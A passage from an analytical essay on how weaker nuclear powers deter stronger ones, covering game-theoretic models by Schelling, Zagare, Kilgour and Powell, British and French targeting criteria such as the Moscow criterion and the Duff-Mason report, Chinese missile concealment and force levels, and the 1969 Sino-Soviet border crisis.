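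A less reliable machine would be better. Suppose it has only a 10 per cent chance of firing after an attack, and that the risk of a false alarm falls in proportion, to 0.5 per cent. The expected loss from accidents drops to 5. If the strong state attacks, it now has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000, an average loss of 10, so it still has reason not to attack. Schelling concluded that the best threat of this kind barely exceeds the minimum needed to deter.

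A weak state would also retaliate if the attack had left it nothing more to lose. After a first strike that killed most of the population, its loss would be 1,000 whether it yielded or retaliated, so a desire for revenge or a standing order would be enough to make it retaliate. But some weapons would have to survive a strike that had destroyed almost everything else, which would be difficult with a small arsenal.

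The bigger difficulty is that the attacker chooses the size of the attack. An attacker who understands the problem will leave the weak state plenty to lose, for example by seizing a province or bombing the airfields but sparing the cities. Even a strike large enough to destroy the French missiles on the Plateau d'Albion would have left most French cities standing, so the president would still have had a reason not to retaliate.

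### Intending to retaliate

Some philosophers have asked whether a state could do without the machine and rely on its leaders' sincere intention to retaliate. If the enemy can tell that they have this intention, he may never attack. Suppose that a state loses 900 if it is attacked and doesn't retaliate, and 1,000 if it does. The enemy is certain to attack a state without the intention, but has only a 10 per cent chance of attacking a state with it. The state without the intention loses 900, while the state with it has an expected loss of 100. The intention is worth having as long as it keeps the chance of attack below 90 per cent. But if the attack does come, the state loses 100 more by retaliating than by dropping the intention.

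Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considered a defender who can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to harm innocent people in return. He argued that forming this intention could be right, because so much is at stake, even though acting on it would be wrong. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he observed that such "evil" intentions may prevent serious offences without harming anyone. But he also argued that a rational and morally good agent cannot have the intention, because it knows that it will have every reason not to act when the time comes. To acquire the intention, leaders would have to make themselves less rational or less good, or give the job to people who already were.

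David Gauthier argued the opposite in a 1984 paper. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier reasoned that forming the intention to retaliate is rational because it is beneficial, and that if an intention is rational, so is the intended act, even when the act itself makes things worse. If Gauthier was right, the backward solution fails, because a rational weak state would retaliate, and a rational strong state would know this and never attack.

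This argument is weakest in moving from the intention to the act. Once the enemy has attacked, retaliating cannot restore the peace that the intention was meant to preserve. The philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, although he thought most of Gauthier's paper was right. He also argued that the puzzles about rationality and morality become the same when the ends are good and the stakes are high, because acting irrationally would then also be wrong.

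Gauthier later retreated, writing in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that his argument sometimes departed significantly from his earlier work, including the 1984 paper. According to a later paper by MacIntosh, the 1984 theory counted it as rational to carry out both threats and assurances, while the 1994 theory covered only assurances. Someone who receives a favour and keeps his promise to return it can end up better off than if he had promised nothing. But a state that retaliates after its threat has failed loses 1,000, when it would have lost only 900 if it had never made the threat.

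Kavka and Lewis seem to have the stronger argument. But even if they are right, a weak state's threat may still deter its enemy, because the enemy cannot be sure what kind of government it faces.

### Doubt about what the weak state prefers

Some governments might prefer destruction to conquest. The game theorists Zagare and Kilgour analyse a game in which the defender may be "Hard", meaning that it would rather fight than concede, or "Soft", meaning that it would rather concede. The challenger knows only the probability that the defender is Hard.

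With the numbers used here, the challenger gains 100 by attacking a Soft defender and loses 1,000 by attacking a Hard one. If p is the probability that the defender is Hard, the challenger breaks even when 100 × (1 − p) = 1,000 × p, which makes p equal to 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. A Soft government is therefore safe without a machine if its enemy sees a one in ten chance that it is Hard. This protection depends on its reputation, which it can lose by giving way in a smaller crisis. A Hard government has trouble proving that it is Hard, because a Soft one would make the same speeches.

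In *Asymmetric Deterrence* (1993), Zagare and Kilgour gave the challenger a second decision. The challenger first accepts the status quo or starts a crisis. The defender then capitulates or resists, and if it resists, the challenger must back down or fight. Each side knows whether it would rather fight than back down but is unsure about the other. "Asymmetric" refers to the players' aims rather than their strength, since only the challenger wants to change the status quo. The solutions are perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which each side makes its best choice given its beliefs and revises those beliefs as it watches the other act.

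In the chapter *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare works through the same sequence of moves with preferences that both sides know. Solving it backwards gives these results:

| Would the challenger rather fight than back down? | Would the defender rather fight than concede? | Does the challenger prefer the status quo to war? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The status quo holds |
| Yes | No | Yes | The defender concedes |
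| Yes | Yes | Yes | The status quo holds |
| Yes | Yes | No | War |

Surprisingly, deterrence succeeds when neither side would fight, even though the defender is bluffing. The defender would resist because it expects the challenger to back down, and the challenger foresees that humiliation and leaves the defender alone. In the last row, the defender really would fight, but war would not hurt the challenger enough to make it prefer peace. Zagare concludes that a threat can deter only if carrying it out would hurt the challenger enough, and that credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient. A bluffing defender does worse in the two-move game because the challenger has no chance to back down.

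In *Modeling 'Massive Retaliation'*, Zagare and Kilgour (1993) found that a Soft defender, which would prefer not to wage war, may also rationally escalate when it is unsure of the challenger's preferences. With the numbers used here, the weak state loses 900 if it concedes, nothing if it resists and the challenger backs down, and 1,000 if it resists and the challenger fights. It should therefore resist if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 90 per cent, or below 5 per cent if it would lose only 50 by conceding.

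Zagare argues that once a threat is severe enough, making war still more damaging eventually stops helping and can make the threat harder to believe. He therefore favours minimum deterrence, a force that is sufficient and no larger, which resembles the French rule of sufficiency. His argument does not hold in every model. In the game with Hard and Soft defenders, a challenger who sees only a 2 per cent chance of facing a Hard one will attack if D is 1,000 but hold back if D is 5,000. French strategists who asked for disproportionate damage were relying on this effect.

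These models do not give firm predictions either. Zagare notes that when the players are uncertain, there is always an equilibrium in which deterrence succeeds, but there are usually others, and some of them allow war under the same conditions.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's solution was to drop the assumption that only a deliberate decision can start a catastrophe. A weak state cannot make anyone believe that it will choose to destroy itself, but it may be able to make a nuclear war more likely, and whether war then breaks out is not entirely its decision. Nobody believes a man in a rowing boat who threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, but the threat is much more convincing if he starts rocking the boat, because it may tip over whether he wants it to or not.

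Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm. Two people roped together can slip from it even if neither would jump. In a crisis, the danger comes from false alarms, panic, misread intentions and officers acting on delegated authority. Even a calm government's decision may depend on which people take part in making it.

Threatening a risk of war, rather than certain war, also leaves a state better off if the threat fails. If a state threatens certain war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, it must either start the war or admit that it was bluffing. But it can fully carry out a threat of a one in twenty chance of war and still have a nineteen in twenty chance of avoiding one.

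Schelling distinguished a threat that leaves something to chance from one that keeps an enemy guessing about what a state will decide. An enemy who knows the weak state still has a choice can guess that it will save itself. France's refusal to define its vital interests mostly creates the second kind of uncertainty. The final warning fits Schelling's theory better, because nobody could know how a war would develop after a French nuclear weapon exploded over a Soviet army.

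Quackenbush objects that the theory depends on accidental war, for which the First World War was the leading example. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined the crisis of July 1914 and found very little evidence that events had moved out of control. Quackenbush concludes that threats left to chance are not credible. This goes too far, since one war that turns out to have been deliberate does not show that nuclear forces on alert carry no risk. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, points to later studies of accidents and of the command of nuclear weapons that supplied much of the evidence Schelling lacked. But the theory depends on the size of the risk, and nobody knows how large it is in a given crisis.

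### How much risk each side will run

Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of catastrophe it would run in order to prevail. Suppose that prevailing gains it w, giving way costs it s, and a catastrophe costs it d. If it runs a risk r and otherwise gets what it wants, its average result is w × (1 − r) − d × r. If it gives way, its result is −s. The risk at which these two are equal is its resolve, R:

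R = (w + s) / (w + d)

For the strong state in the example, w is 100, s is 0 and d is 1,000, so its resolve is 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. The weak state only keeps what it has if it prevails, so its w is 0. It loses 900 by yielding and 1,000 in a catastrophe, so its resolve is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent.

The weak state can therefore raise the risk to 10 per cent, far below its own limit, and the strong state should withdraw. The weak state's expected loss from running that risk is 100, compared with 900 from yielding. This strategy does not require the weak state to choose suicide or its leaders to be insane.

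The attacker's calculation gave 10 per cent for the same prize and damage because he kept the prize even after retaliation. Here he also loses the prize in a catastrophe, so he accepts slightly less risk.

Now suppose the quarrel is over an outlying island and the weak state would lose only 50 by yielding. Its resolve falls to 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. The strong state will still go up to 9 per cent, so the weak one gives way first, even though both sides have the same weapons as before. This happens whenever the weak state's stake is below about 91, so a small nuclear force may protect a country's existence but do little for its more distant interests.

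The formula can make deterrence look too easy. With D at only 200, the strong state's resolve rises to 33 per cent, still far below the weak state's 90. The strong state would become the more resolute only if D fell below about 11, much less than the value of the prize. This result depends on the assumption that the strong state loses the prize in a catastrophe. If the strong state can keep the prize, damage smaller than the prize never deters it.

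### Bidding with risk

Powell treats a crisis as an auction in which states bid risk instead of money. The state willing to run the greater risk wins, but both bear the risk that builds up until one quits. When both know which is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute state would run a risk and still lose. Crises occur when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute one.

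In Powell's basic example, each state believes there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. It stops well short of its limit because holding on longer makes the other state more likely to quit but does not guarantee that it will.

Powell then applied the model to the United States and a small nuclear state. The United States first decides whether to intervene against the small state, which then decides whether to resist. The bidding begins only if the small state resists. He assumed that the small state's losses from conventional fighting would be 10 per cent of its losses from a nuclear catastrophe, and that the figure for the United States would be 1 per cent. The more resolute the small state appears, the less likely the United States is to intervene and the more likely the small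 state is to resist. As the small state's apparent resolve grows, the danger of nuclear war rises, peaks when neither side can tell which is more resolute, and falls once the small state is clearly the more resolute.

When the survival of the small state's rulers is at stake, Powell expects them to run more risk to stay in power than the United States would run to remove them. Nuclear weapons would then strongly discourage any American attempt to overthrow them. This is the best formal support for deterrence of the strong by the weak, but it depends mostly on the assumption about who cares more, which is a premise of the auction and not a result.

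In the model, states can decide when to quit but cannot speed up or slow down the crisis, and their stakes stay fixed throughout. A real government that has publicly refused to yield for two weeks may have much more to lose by yielding than it did at the start. Powell described his parameter values as only suggestive.

### A shield against a small arsenal

Powell models missile defence as a reduction in damage. If a defence has effectiveness e, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, the expected damage from an attack falls from d to (1 − e) × d. The defended state then acts as if it were more resolute.

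In the example, a defence that is 50 per cent effective raises the strong state's resolve from 9 to 17 per cent. A 90 per cent effective defence raises it to 50 per cent, and a 95 per cent effective one to 67 per cent. The strong state's resolve exceeds the weak state's 90 per cent only when the defence is about 99 per cent effective. If the strong state could keep the prize after retaliation, a defence about 89 per cent effective would be enough. Former defence secretary William Perry, whom Powell cites, thought an American system might reach 80 to 90 per cent effectiveness on the test range and much less in operation.

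For his missile-defence results, Powell assumed that the United States was 90 per cent confident that the small state's resolve was at least 10 per cent. He also assumed that the small state saw an even chance that American resolve without missile defences was 10 per cent or less. Defences made the United States more likely to intervene and the small state less likely to resist, but both effects were small unless the defences were very good.

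In the model, missile defences make nuclear war more likely at most levels of effectiveness. Without defences, the United States would usually leave a determined opponent alone. With a fairly good shield it presses harder, while the opponent still thinks it can win, and neither knows who will quit first. The chance that a nuclear weapon reaches the United States also rises at first, even after allowing for the missiles that the defence stops, and falls only when the defence is extremely effective. This happens even though nobody in the model overestimates the shield. American leaders accept the extra danger because they get their way more often, which by their own values leaves them better off overall. An imperfect shield therefore weakens a small state's threat, but the threat is still dangerous to ignore.

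### Blackmail and assurance

These formulas apply regardless of who is in the right. A small state that can deter an invasion by creating a risk of nuclear war can also use that risk to make demands. Schelling imagined a European country with a modest nuclear force that tells the Soviet Union to get out of Hungary. Moscow ignores the threat because carrying it out would be suicide. The country then sends one missile a day over the Soviet Union, each carrying a nuclear weapon that a random device will detonate somewhere along the way unless the missile is shot down first. Neither side wants a general war, but neither can be sure of preventing one while the flights continue.

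Blackmail is harder than defence, although the formula gives the victim only a small advantage. Suppose the weak state demands money worth 100 to either side, and a catastrophe would do each 1,000 worth of damage. The blackmailer's resolve is 100/1,100, or 9.1 per cent, because a catastrophe would also deprive it of the money it hoped to gain. The victim's resolve is 100/1,000, or 10 per cent. If both knew these figures, the victim would refuse and the blackmailer would give up. But neither could measure such a small difference, and in Powell's auction, crises become dangerous when the two sides' resolve is this close.

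The victim's resolve also depends on whether it expects more demands after giving in. If it would lose 20 by meeting a demand and believes there will be no others, its resolve is only 2 per cent, and it may well give in. If it expects nine more demands of the same size, it would lose 200 by giving in and its resolve rises to 20 per cent, so a blackmailer who cannot convincingly promise to stop may get nothing.

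A weak state that only wants to be left alone must also assure the strong state that it will be safe if it does not attack. Suppose the strong state expects a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even if it holds back. Holding back then has an expected loss of 100, so s is 100 instead of 0, and the strong state's resolve rises from 9 to 18 per cent. The weak state must create twice as much risk to deter the same attack.

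Hair-trigger machines and deliberate recklessness make retaliation more believable, but they also make a catastrophe more likely when nobody has attacked. This limits how far a weak state can rely on them. It needs the risk to stay close to zero unless its enemy attacks, and to jump above 9 per cent if the enemy does.

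## How much damage small nuclear powers planned to inflict

D, the damage, is an input to the models. Defence planners had to choose a figure for it, because the number of weapons their governments would buy depended on it. Their records show how much damage officials in Washington, Paris and London thought would deter the Soviet Union, but not whether Soviet leaders agreed.

The best-known figures are American. Under Robert McNamara the Pentagon aimed at "assured destruction", which Friel (2012) defines as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after absorbing an attack on American nuclear forces. In one version this meant killing 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying 75 per cent of Soviet industry, which McNamara's staff thought would take the equivalent of about 400 one-megaton bombs. A less demanding version from 1966 called for killing 22.5 per cent of the population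 and destroying about half of industrial production, which reportedly still meant destroying 100 cities. The Pentagon chose these levels largely because more warheads would have done little extra damage. It did not base them on what Soviet leaders might gain from a war, so it had a figure for D but no figure for V to compare it with.

No small power could do that much damage in the 1960s. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered extremely well, which suggested that deterring it might require a great deal of damage. But it suffered those losses while fighting off an invasion that threatened its existence. Its leaders might not have accepted a tenth as many deaths to occupy France.

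### French figures

In a much-quoted remark, de Gaulle reportedly promised that within ten years France would be able to kill 80 million Russians. The other figures he gave in private were lower and kept changing. In 1961 he told his commanders to plan to destroy about half of the Soviet Union's "economic function". In 1962 he said that France would soon be able to kill 20 million people, and in 1963 he spoke of 40 to 50 million by 1971. Gallois usually counted cities rather than deaths, and regularly mentioned about 30.

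*Minimum Nuclear Deterrence Research* (Giles, Cleary and Ledgerwood, 2003), a study for the American Defense Department, describes a French ratio of one to one, which in the 1960s meant being able to kill about 45 million Soviet citizens. Giscard targeted 40 per cent of Soviet economic capacity west of the Urals.

For most of this time the French force fell far short of the figures. In 1966 its 36 bombers carried about 2 megatons in total. Poirier thought that by 1970 France had a 50 per cent chance of killing 14 to 18 million people. In 1974 an American analyst calculated that 85 one-megaton warheads would cover the 50 main cities of the western Soviet Union, which held 46 million people. By 1981 France had 82 such warheads and a total of about 84 megatons. If the one-to-one ratio had been the minimum for deterrence, France would have had no deterrent until about 1980. De Gaulle can hardly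 have believed this, since he had also said that tearing off an arm would be enough.

### From warheads built to cities destroyed

Comparing 82 warheads with 85 also assumes that every French warhead would reach its target. A force that has to strike second loses weapons at each of several steps. Suppose a state has built 100 warheads and needs one for each city. The table uses invented percentages to trace them through a surprise attack, first with all 100 on bombers at a few airfields and then with all 100 on five submarines, two of which are always at sea.

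| Step | Bombers on airfields | Missiles on submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads built | 100 | 100 |
| Survive the first strike | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| Work properly | 8 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Get through defences | 4 (50%) | 16 (50%) |
| Cities destroyed | 4 | 16 |

If Soviet leaders value the prize at 100 units and each lost city at 50, the bombers threaten 200 units of damage and the submarines 800. The expected damage then equals the value of the prize when the probability of retaliation is 50 per cent for the bombers and 12.5 per cent for the submarines. Because the percentages are multiplied together, the state gains most by raising the lowest one. Making every bomber work perfectly would add only one city to the number destroyed, while moving the warheads to sea would add twelve.

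In 1958, Wohlstetter objected that an attacker could destroy small nuclear forces on the ground. He thought America's allies were especially vulnerable because they were so close to the Soviet Union. Soviet forces could deliver perhaps 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on nearby bases as at intercontinental range, with far less warning and with missiles more than twice as accurate. Spreading the bombers over more airfields was a poor remedy, because a squadron of heavy bombers cost about $500 million over five years and a single $16 million missile might destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he estimated the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or more.

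Gallois had used what he called "simple arithmetic" to argue that a surprise attack on French missile sites was hopelessly difficult. Wohlstetter replied that this result rested on unstated and very optimistic assumptions about how much blast the sites could withstand. He accepted that a minor power could deter an attack on itself with less retaliation than the United States would need. But he doubted that many minor powers would manage it, because they had less money and worse locations than the United States.

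Submarines were the best reply to this argument, because an attacker can target an airfield years in advance but has to find a submarine on the day of the attack. Wohlstetter himself granted that Polaris, the American submarine missile then in development, had particular advantages in surviving an attack, but he expected it to have trouble after that. An enemy could jam the order to fire or destroy the headquarters that sent it, and such a small missile could carry few decoys. Shelters would also reduce the damage. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if they had strong shelters.

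Averages also make submarines look more dependable than they are. In the table, each of the two boats at sea destroys eight cities. If the enemy finds one boat, the state loses half of its retaliation, and if the enemy finds both, it loses all of it. For long periods Britain could keep only one boat on patrol, so it would have had either its full second strike or none.

### Britain and the Moscow criterion

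Britain's government files contain a detailed record of its calculations, which Ainslie (2013) traces in *Unacceptable Damage*. Ainslie wrote for a group that campaigns against British nuclear weapons, but he quotes the documents at length, and the quotations are often enough to support his argument.

In the late 1950s a British military research group known as JIGSAW studied Second World War bombing to find out when a society stops functioning, a point it called "breakdown". It concluded that a city would break down if an attack destroyed between 30 and 50 per cent of its buildings. It estimated that breaking down the Soviet Union as a whole would take anywhere from 100 to 17,670 one-megaton warheads. In 1959 officials instead chose a target of 40 cities, which would have killed 38 million people. The chairman of their own committee thought the number arbitrary and excessive, and proposed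 10. The air force considered 10 too few, the Treasury wanted a low number to save money, and ministers settled on 15.

The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, tried again in 1962. It scored Soviet cities on population, industry, administration and military headquarters. It judged that losing 20 major cities would be an unacceptable blow, but also that losing the five largest would put the Soviet Union at an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. The five included Moscow, so officials called this second test the Moscow criterion. The committee deliberately ignored psychological and political factors, though these would have heavily influenced whether Soviet leaders found the damage unacceptable.

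Later that year Britain obtained Polaris from the United States. Its four submarines could carry 64 missiles, but it could count on having only one submarine at sea, carrying 16. Officials expected 13 of these to reach their targets, enough to destroy Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities. One submarine was therefore enough to meet the five-city test, but the 20-city test required two. In 1964 the head of the navy cited the 20-city test when he asked for a fifth submarine, which he did not get.

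Michael Quinlan, a defence official who drafted much of Britain's nuclear policy, later admitted that planners had rarely worked out a requirement and then built a force to meet it. They mostly looked at what the existing or planned force could do and asked whether that was enough. This makes the British numbers weak evidence of how much damage deterrence needs. In 1971 the defence ministry's chief scientist, Hermann Bondi, suggested that for purely national purposes the loss of Riga or Odessa might be "quite sufficient". A colleague asked whether he would like to explain to the French that Britain had designed its force to have a 50 per cent chance of destroying Riga. Bondi revised his paper, although the objection was about how the French would see the figure and neither man had evidence of how Soviet leaders would see it.

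The Soviet missile defences around Moscow, which could intercept warheads above the atmosphere, soon risked making even the five-city test impossible to meet. A 1972 defence ministry study used these defences as an argument for attacking the area they covered. According to the study, the Soviet Union had shown what it valued most by choosing what to defend, so a force that could get through the defences would necessarily threaten unacceptable damage. This was better reasoning than awarding points to cities, because it was based on something the Soviet government had done. But the defences gave no reason to think that Soviet leaders would have accepted the loss of ten other cities.

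Britain responded with Chevaline, a programme to fit Polaris with decoys to swamp the defences and warheads better able to withstand them. *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles* (Burr, 2021) describes how the United States helped, partly by letting Britain test nuclear devices in Nevada. One of Henry Kissinger's aides reported that the British wanted to be sure of reaching Moscow even if they had to fight alone. Chevaline entered service in 1982 and cost about a billion pounds. Even then, according to Giles and colleagues, destroying Moscow would probably have taken a submarine's entire load of 16 missiles, which had once been enough for seven or eight cities.

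From 1976 to 1982, Britain could not guarantee the damage to Moscow that its own standard required when it had only one submarine at sea. At those times, it planned to attack five or ten undefended cities instead. Britain was not attacked during those six years, which might mean that the standard was too strict, but the Soviet Union also had to worry about American forces throughout.

### The Duff-Mason options

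In October 1977 Foreign Secretary David Owen and Chancellor Denis Healey questioned whether Britain needed to be able to destroy Moscow. Officials turned the resulting inquiry into a study of what should replace Polaris. Sir Antony Duff of the Foreign Office led the work on damage, and Ron Mason, by then the defence ministry's chief scientist, led the work on weapons.

The Duff-Mason report of 1978 used two measures of unacceptable damage. The damage could outweigh what the Soviet Union would gain by eliminating Britain or seizing its resources, which is the attacker's sum again. Alternatively, it could leave the Soviet Union unable to compete with the United States and China for a considerable time. The second measure does not depend on what Britain is worth as a prize, and it can require much more damage. The report then gave these options:

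1. Destroy the government's command centres, including bunkers, in and around Moscow.
2. Cause breakdown in Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities.
3. Leave Moscow alone and either cause breakdown in ten other cities or hit 30 targets with one warhead each.

The planners now defined breakdown as severe damage to 40 per cent of a city's buildings, which they expected to kill at least 40 per cent of the people there. They considered exploding the warheads on the ground to counter Soviet shelters. This would damage fewer buildings, but in still air it could spread lethal fallout over more than half of Leningrad.

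The report ranked the options from the most certain deterrent to the least, but judged any of them adequate. If the third option was adequate, Britain did not need to reach Moscow, yet it was spending heavily on Chevaline to do so. Senior officials saw the problem and persuaded Prime Minister James Callaghan to keep the report from Owen and Healey for about six months, during which he approved another year of funding for Chevaline.

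In his own paper, Owen doubted that Soviet leaders would risk even one major city for "the limited prize of an attack on Britain alone", and he proposed a criterion of one million deaths anywhere in the Soviet Union. Quinlan replied that this was about a tenth of what Britain needed. Owen's argument is closer to the logic by which weaker powers deter stronger ones, because he compared the damage with what the Soviet Union would gain. Quinlan's higher figure made more allowance for the possibility that Soviet leaders would doubt Britain's willingness to fire. Neither man could support his number with evidence of what the Soviet government thought. The ministers who discussed the report in December 1978 found all its criteria too destructive.

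Margaret Thatcher's government chose the American Trident missile, whose later version was accurate enough to attack bunkers. In 1980 it said publicly that Trident would threaten "key aspects of Soviet power", which was meant to suggest something other than bombing cities. But the difference for people in Moscow might have been small. *Distinction Without a Difference*, a study that reconstructed target lists partly from the Duff-Mason report, estimated that attacks on the leadership would have killed 3 to 10 million civilians, compared with 13 million in an attack on the population.

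Soviet missile defences hint at how Moscow saw small nuclear powers. Quinlan argued in 1977 that the defences must be directed at Britain, France or China, because the United States could easily have overwhelmed them. If he was right, Soviet leaders took the smaller forces seriously enough to spend heavily on stopping them. But he was making the case for Chevaline at the time, and a government can also build a limited defence against an accidental launch.

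### China's hidden missiles

China settled for a much smaller force. When Giles and colleagues studied it in 2003, it had at most 24 missiles that could reach the United States, and Chinese strategists speculated that Washington would not risk even a single city in a conflict with China. China said little about the size or location of its arsenal, relying on the enemy's doubt about whether a first strike would destroy every weapon.

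Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 missiles, independently of the others. He has only a 12 per cent chance of destroying all of them. Even with a 99 per cent chance per missile, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. If a surviving missile is certain to be fired and would do 1,000 units of damage, his expected loss is at least 180 units, which is more than a prize worth 100 units.

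Hiding missiles makes a first strike riskier for the attacker. His 99 per cent chance of destroying a missile applies only to those he has found. If he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he has missed one, greater accuracy cannot bring the risk that one survives below 20 per cent. A state with little money can create this doubt with tunnels, decoys and secrecy, for much less than the cost of building hundreds of missiles.

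Concealing weapons deters an attacker only if he knows that his information may be incomplete. Wohlstetter complained that some writers took comfort from uncertainty in general, although the defender's uncertainty does nothing to stop an attack. Concealment therefore gives little protection against a government that wrongly believes it has found every weapon. China faced the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 with a very new arsenal. Concealment also doesn't protect a missile after launch, so a defence that can stop the one or two missiles that survive an attack removes much of the benefit.

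### Force levels in 2026

China has since moved far from this model. The US Defense Department reported in December 2025 that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built more than 300 new missile silos. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each silo would use more than 600, some of them possibly on empty silos.

American missile defence gives China one reason to build more nuclear weapons. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage eleven. That might be enough to stop whatever survived a first strike on a force of 24 missiles, but it would make little difference against a hundred surviving warheads. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a far larger shield, now called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors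 in orbit. The order covers attacks by major powers, whereas earlier American policy had aimed mainly at small attacks from countries such as North Korea. Smaller nuclear powers have to plan for such a shield long before anyone knows whether it works, because a new submarine or missile takes a decade or more to build.

The need to overcome defences does not by itself easily explain a Chinese force of 1,000 warheads. Even with the harsh figures used for bombers in the table, that many would destroy 40 cities, far more than the handful on which China once relied. Chinese planners may expect American weapons to become much better at destroying silos. They may also want forces for a limited nuclear exchange, or for discouraging American intervention over Taiwan. We cannot tell from the number of warheads which of these reasons they have in mind.

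The European forces are growing from a smaller base. France had fewer than 300 warheads before the increase Macron announced. Britain had promised to reduce its stockpile to 180 by the mid-2020s but, as Burr recounts, it dropped that promise in 2021 and said it would raise the number to 260. Under present policy, each British submarine can carry 40 warheads, which is the table's figure for warheads at sea. With the same invented percentages, one submarine could destroy 16 cities, or about three if defences stopped 90 per cent of the warheads instead of half.

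The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that better accuracy and sensors are making nuclear forces easier to destroy before they launch. Suppose a first strike once destroyed 90 per cent of a state's silos and now destroys 98 per cent. Of 100 missiles, two would then survive instead of ten. If the state needs ten survivors to deter an attack, the minimum force has risen from 100 missiles to 500, although neither what the attacker stands to gain nor the damage it would find unacceptable has changed.

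This argument is strongest for silos, which cannot move. Countries can respond to better sensors by changing the routes of their mobile launchers and submarines, using decoys or making them quieter, and an attacker has to find all of them at nearly the same time without having been able to rehearse it. Improved satellites, underwater sensors and artificial intelligence might still make the search easier. A country with one submarine on patrol would have an adequate force until an enemy could reliably follow that boat, so it would lose its deterrent suddenly rather than threaten gradually fewer cities.

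## Crises between unequal nuclear powers

British and French planners could only guess how much damage they had to threaten to deter an attack. Crises offer better evidence, because a strong state sometimes comes close to attacking a weaker nuclear-armed one, and its government records may later show why it held back.

A crisis counts as a success for the weaker side if the stronger side wanted to attack, could have attacked, and held back because of the damage the weaker side threatened. This test is hard to meet because it excludes crises in which nobody wanted to attack or the attacker's own allies vetoed the attack, and because governments seldom record that they were afraid.

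The Soviet Union never attacked France, but that alone does not show that the French nuclear force deterred it. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack without the force had been 1 per cent a year. The 25 years of peace from 1966 to 1991 would then have been 78 per cent likely anyway, so they are hardly evidence that the force worked. If the chance had been 10 per cent a year, peace would have been only 7 per cent likely without the force, and the fact that it lasted would be much better evidence. But anyone using the 10 per cent figure must first show that Moscow was that eager to attack.

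War plans do not show that the French nuclear force deterred a Soviet attack. A Czechoslovak army plan from 1964, which historians found in Prague after the Cold War, had Warsaw Pact troops heading for Lyon by about the ninth day. But the plan assumed that NATO had attacked first, and armies plan for many wars that their governments don't want. Scholars still disagree about the effect of even the far larger American arsenal. Lebow and Stein point out in *Deterrence and the Cold War* that most strategists believe it restrained Moscow, while critics regard nuclear weapons as a root cause of the conflict. The effect of the French force is even harder to judge because France never faced the Soviet Union alone.

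### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers crossed onto Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both China and the Soviet Union claimed. The next morning they ambushed a Soviet patrol and killed dozens of men. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, argues that Mao Zedong meant to warn Moscow off. The two communist states had fallen out, Soviet divisions were gathering on the border, and the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. Gerson finds little sign that nuclear weapons affected Mao's decision, and the enormous Soviet arsenal failed to deter a small attack by a much weaker country.

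Soviet forces struck back on 15 March with at least 50 tanks and armoured vehicles and about 10,000 artillery rounds. Moscow then proposed talks while making nuclear threats, including in Mandarin radio broadcasts. Beijing paid little attention to either, and Premier Zhou Enlai called the threats "an empty show of strength". In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacking Chinese nuclear sites. In August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang. Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.

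The hardest part of the case is establishing whether Moscow really considered attacking China. The best-known account is the memoir of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected. He wrote that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to use multi-megaton weapons to remove the Chinese threat "once and for all". Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, replied that a massive attack would mean world war, and that after a limited one China would fight on relentlessly. If this is accurate, it comes close to meeting the test, which requires a proposal to attack and an objection based on the damage that would follow. But Burr (2001) calls the memoir controversial in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, a collection of declassified American papers. The collection also includes a cable from September 1969 in which Shevchenko assured an American diplomat that Moscow was ready to use large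 nuclear weapons, which is what the Soviet government wanted Americans to believe at the time.

American officials disagreed about Soviet intentions. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1969, analysts saw "some chance" that Moscow might think it could hit China's nuclear sites without starting a long war. The State Department put the likelihood of a strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty" and dismissed Davydov's question as a curiosity. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such a thing lightly. Gerson concludes that no available evidence shows Moscow ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, although it may have considered a conventional one more seriously.

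China could have done very little nuclear damage to the Soviet Union in return. The CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten DF-2 missiles and a handful of bombers. The DF-2 had a range of roughly 1,250 kilometres, so it might have reached Vladivostok or Khabarovsk but not Moscow. Its liquid fuel also made it slow to launch. Mao told an Australian visitor in 1968 that China was in a sense "still a non-nuclear power". Most Soviet military specialists agreed with him and did not expect the missiles to survive a first strike. American analysts were less sure that an attacker could find them all, and China later based its force planning on that doubt.

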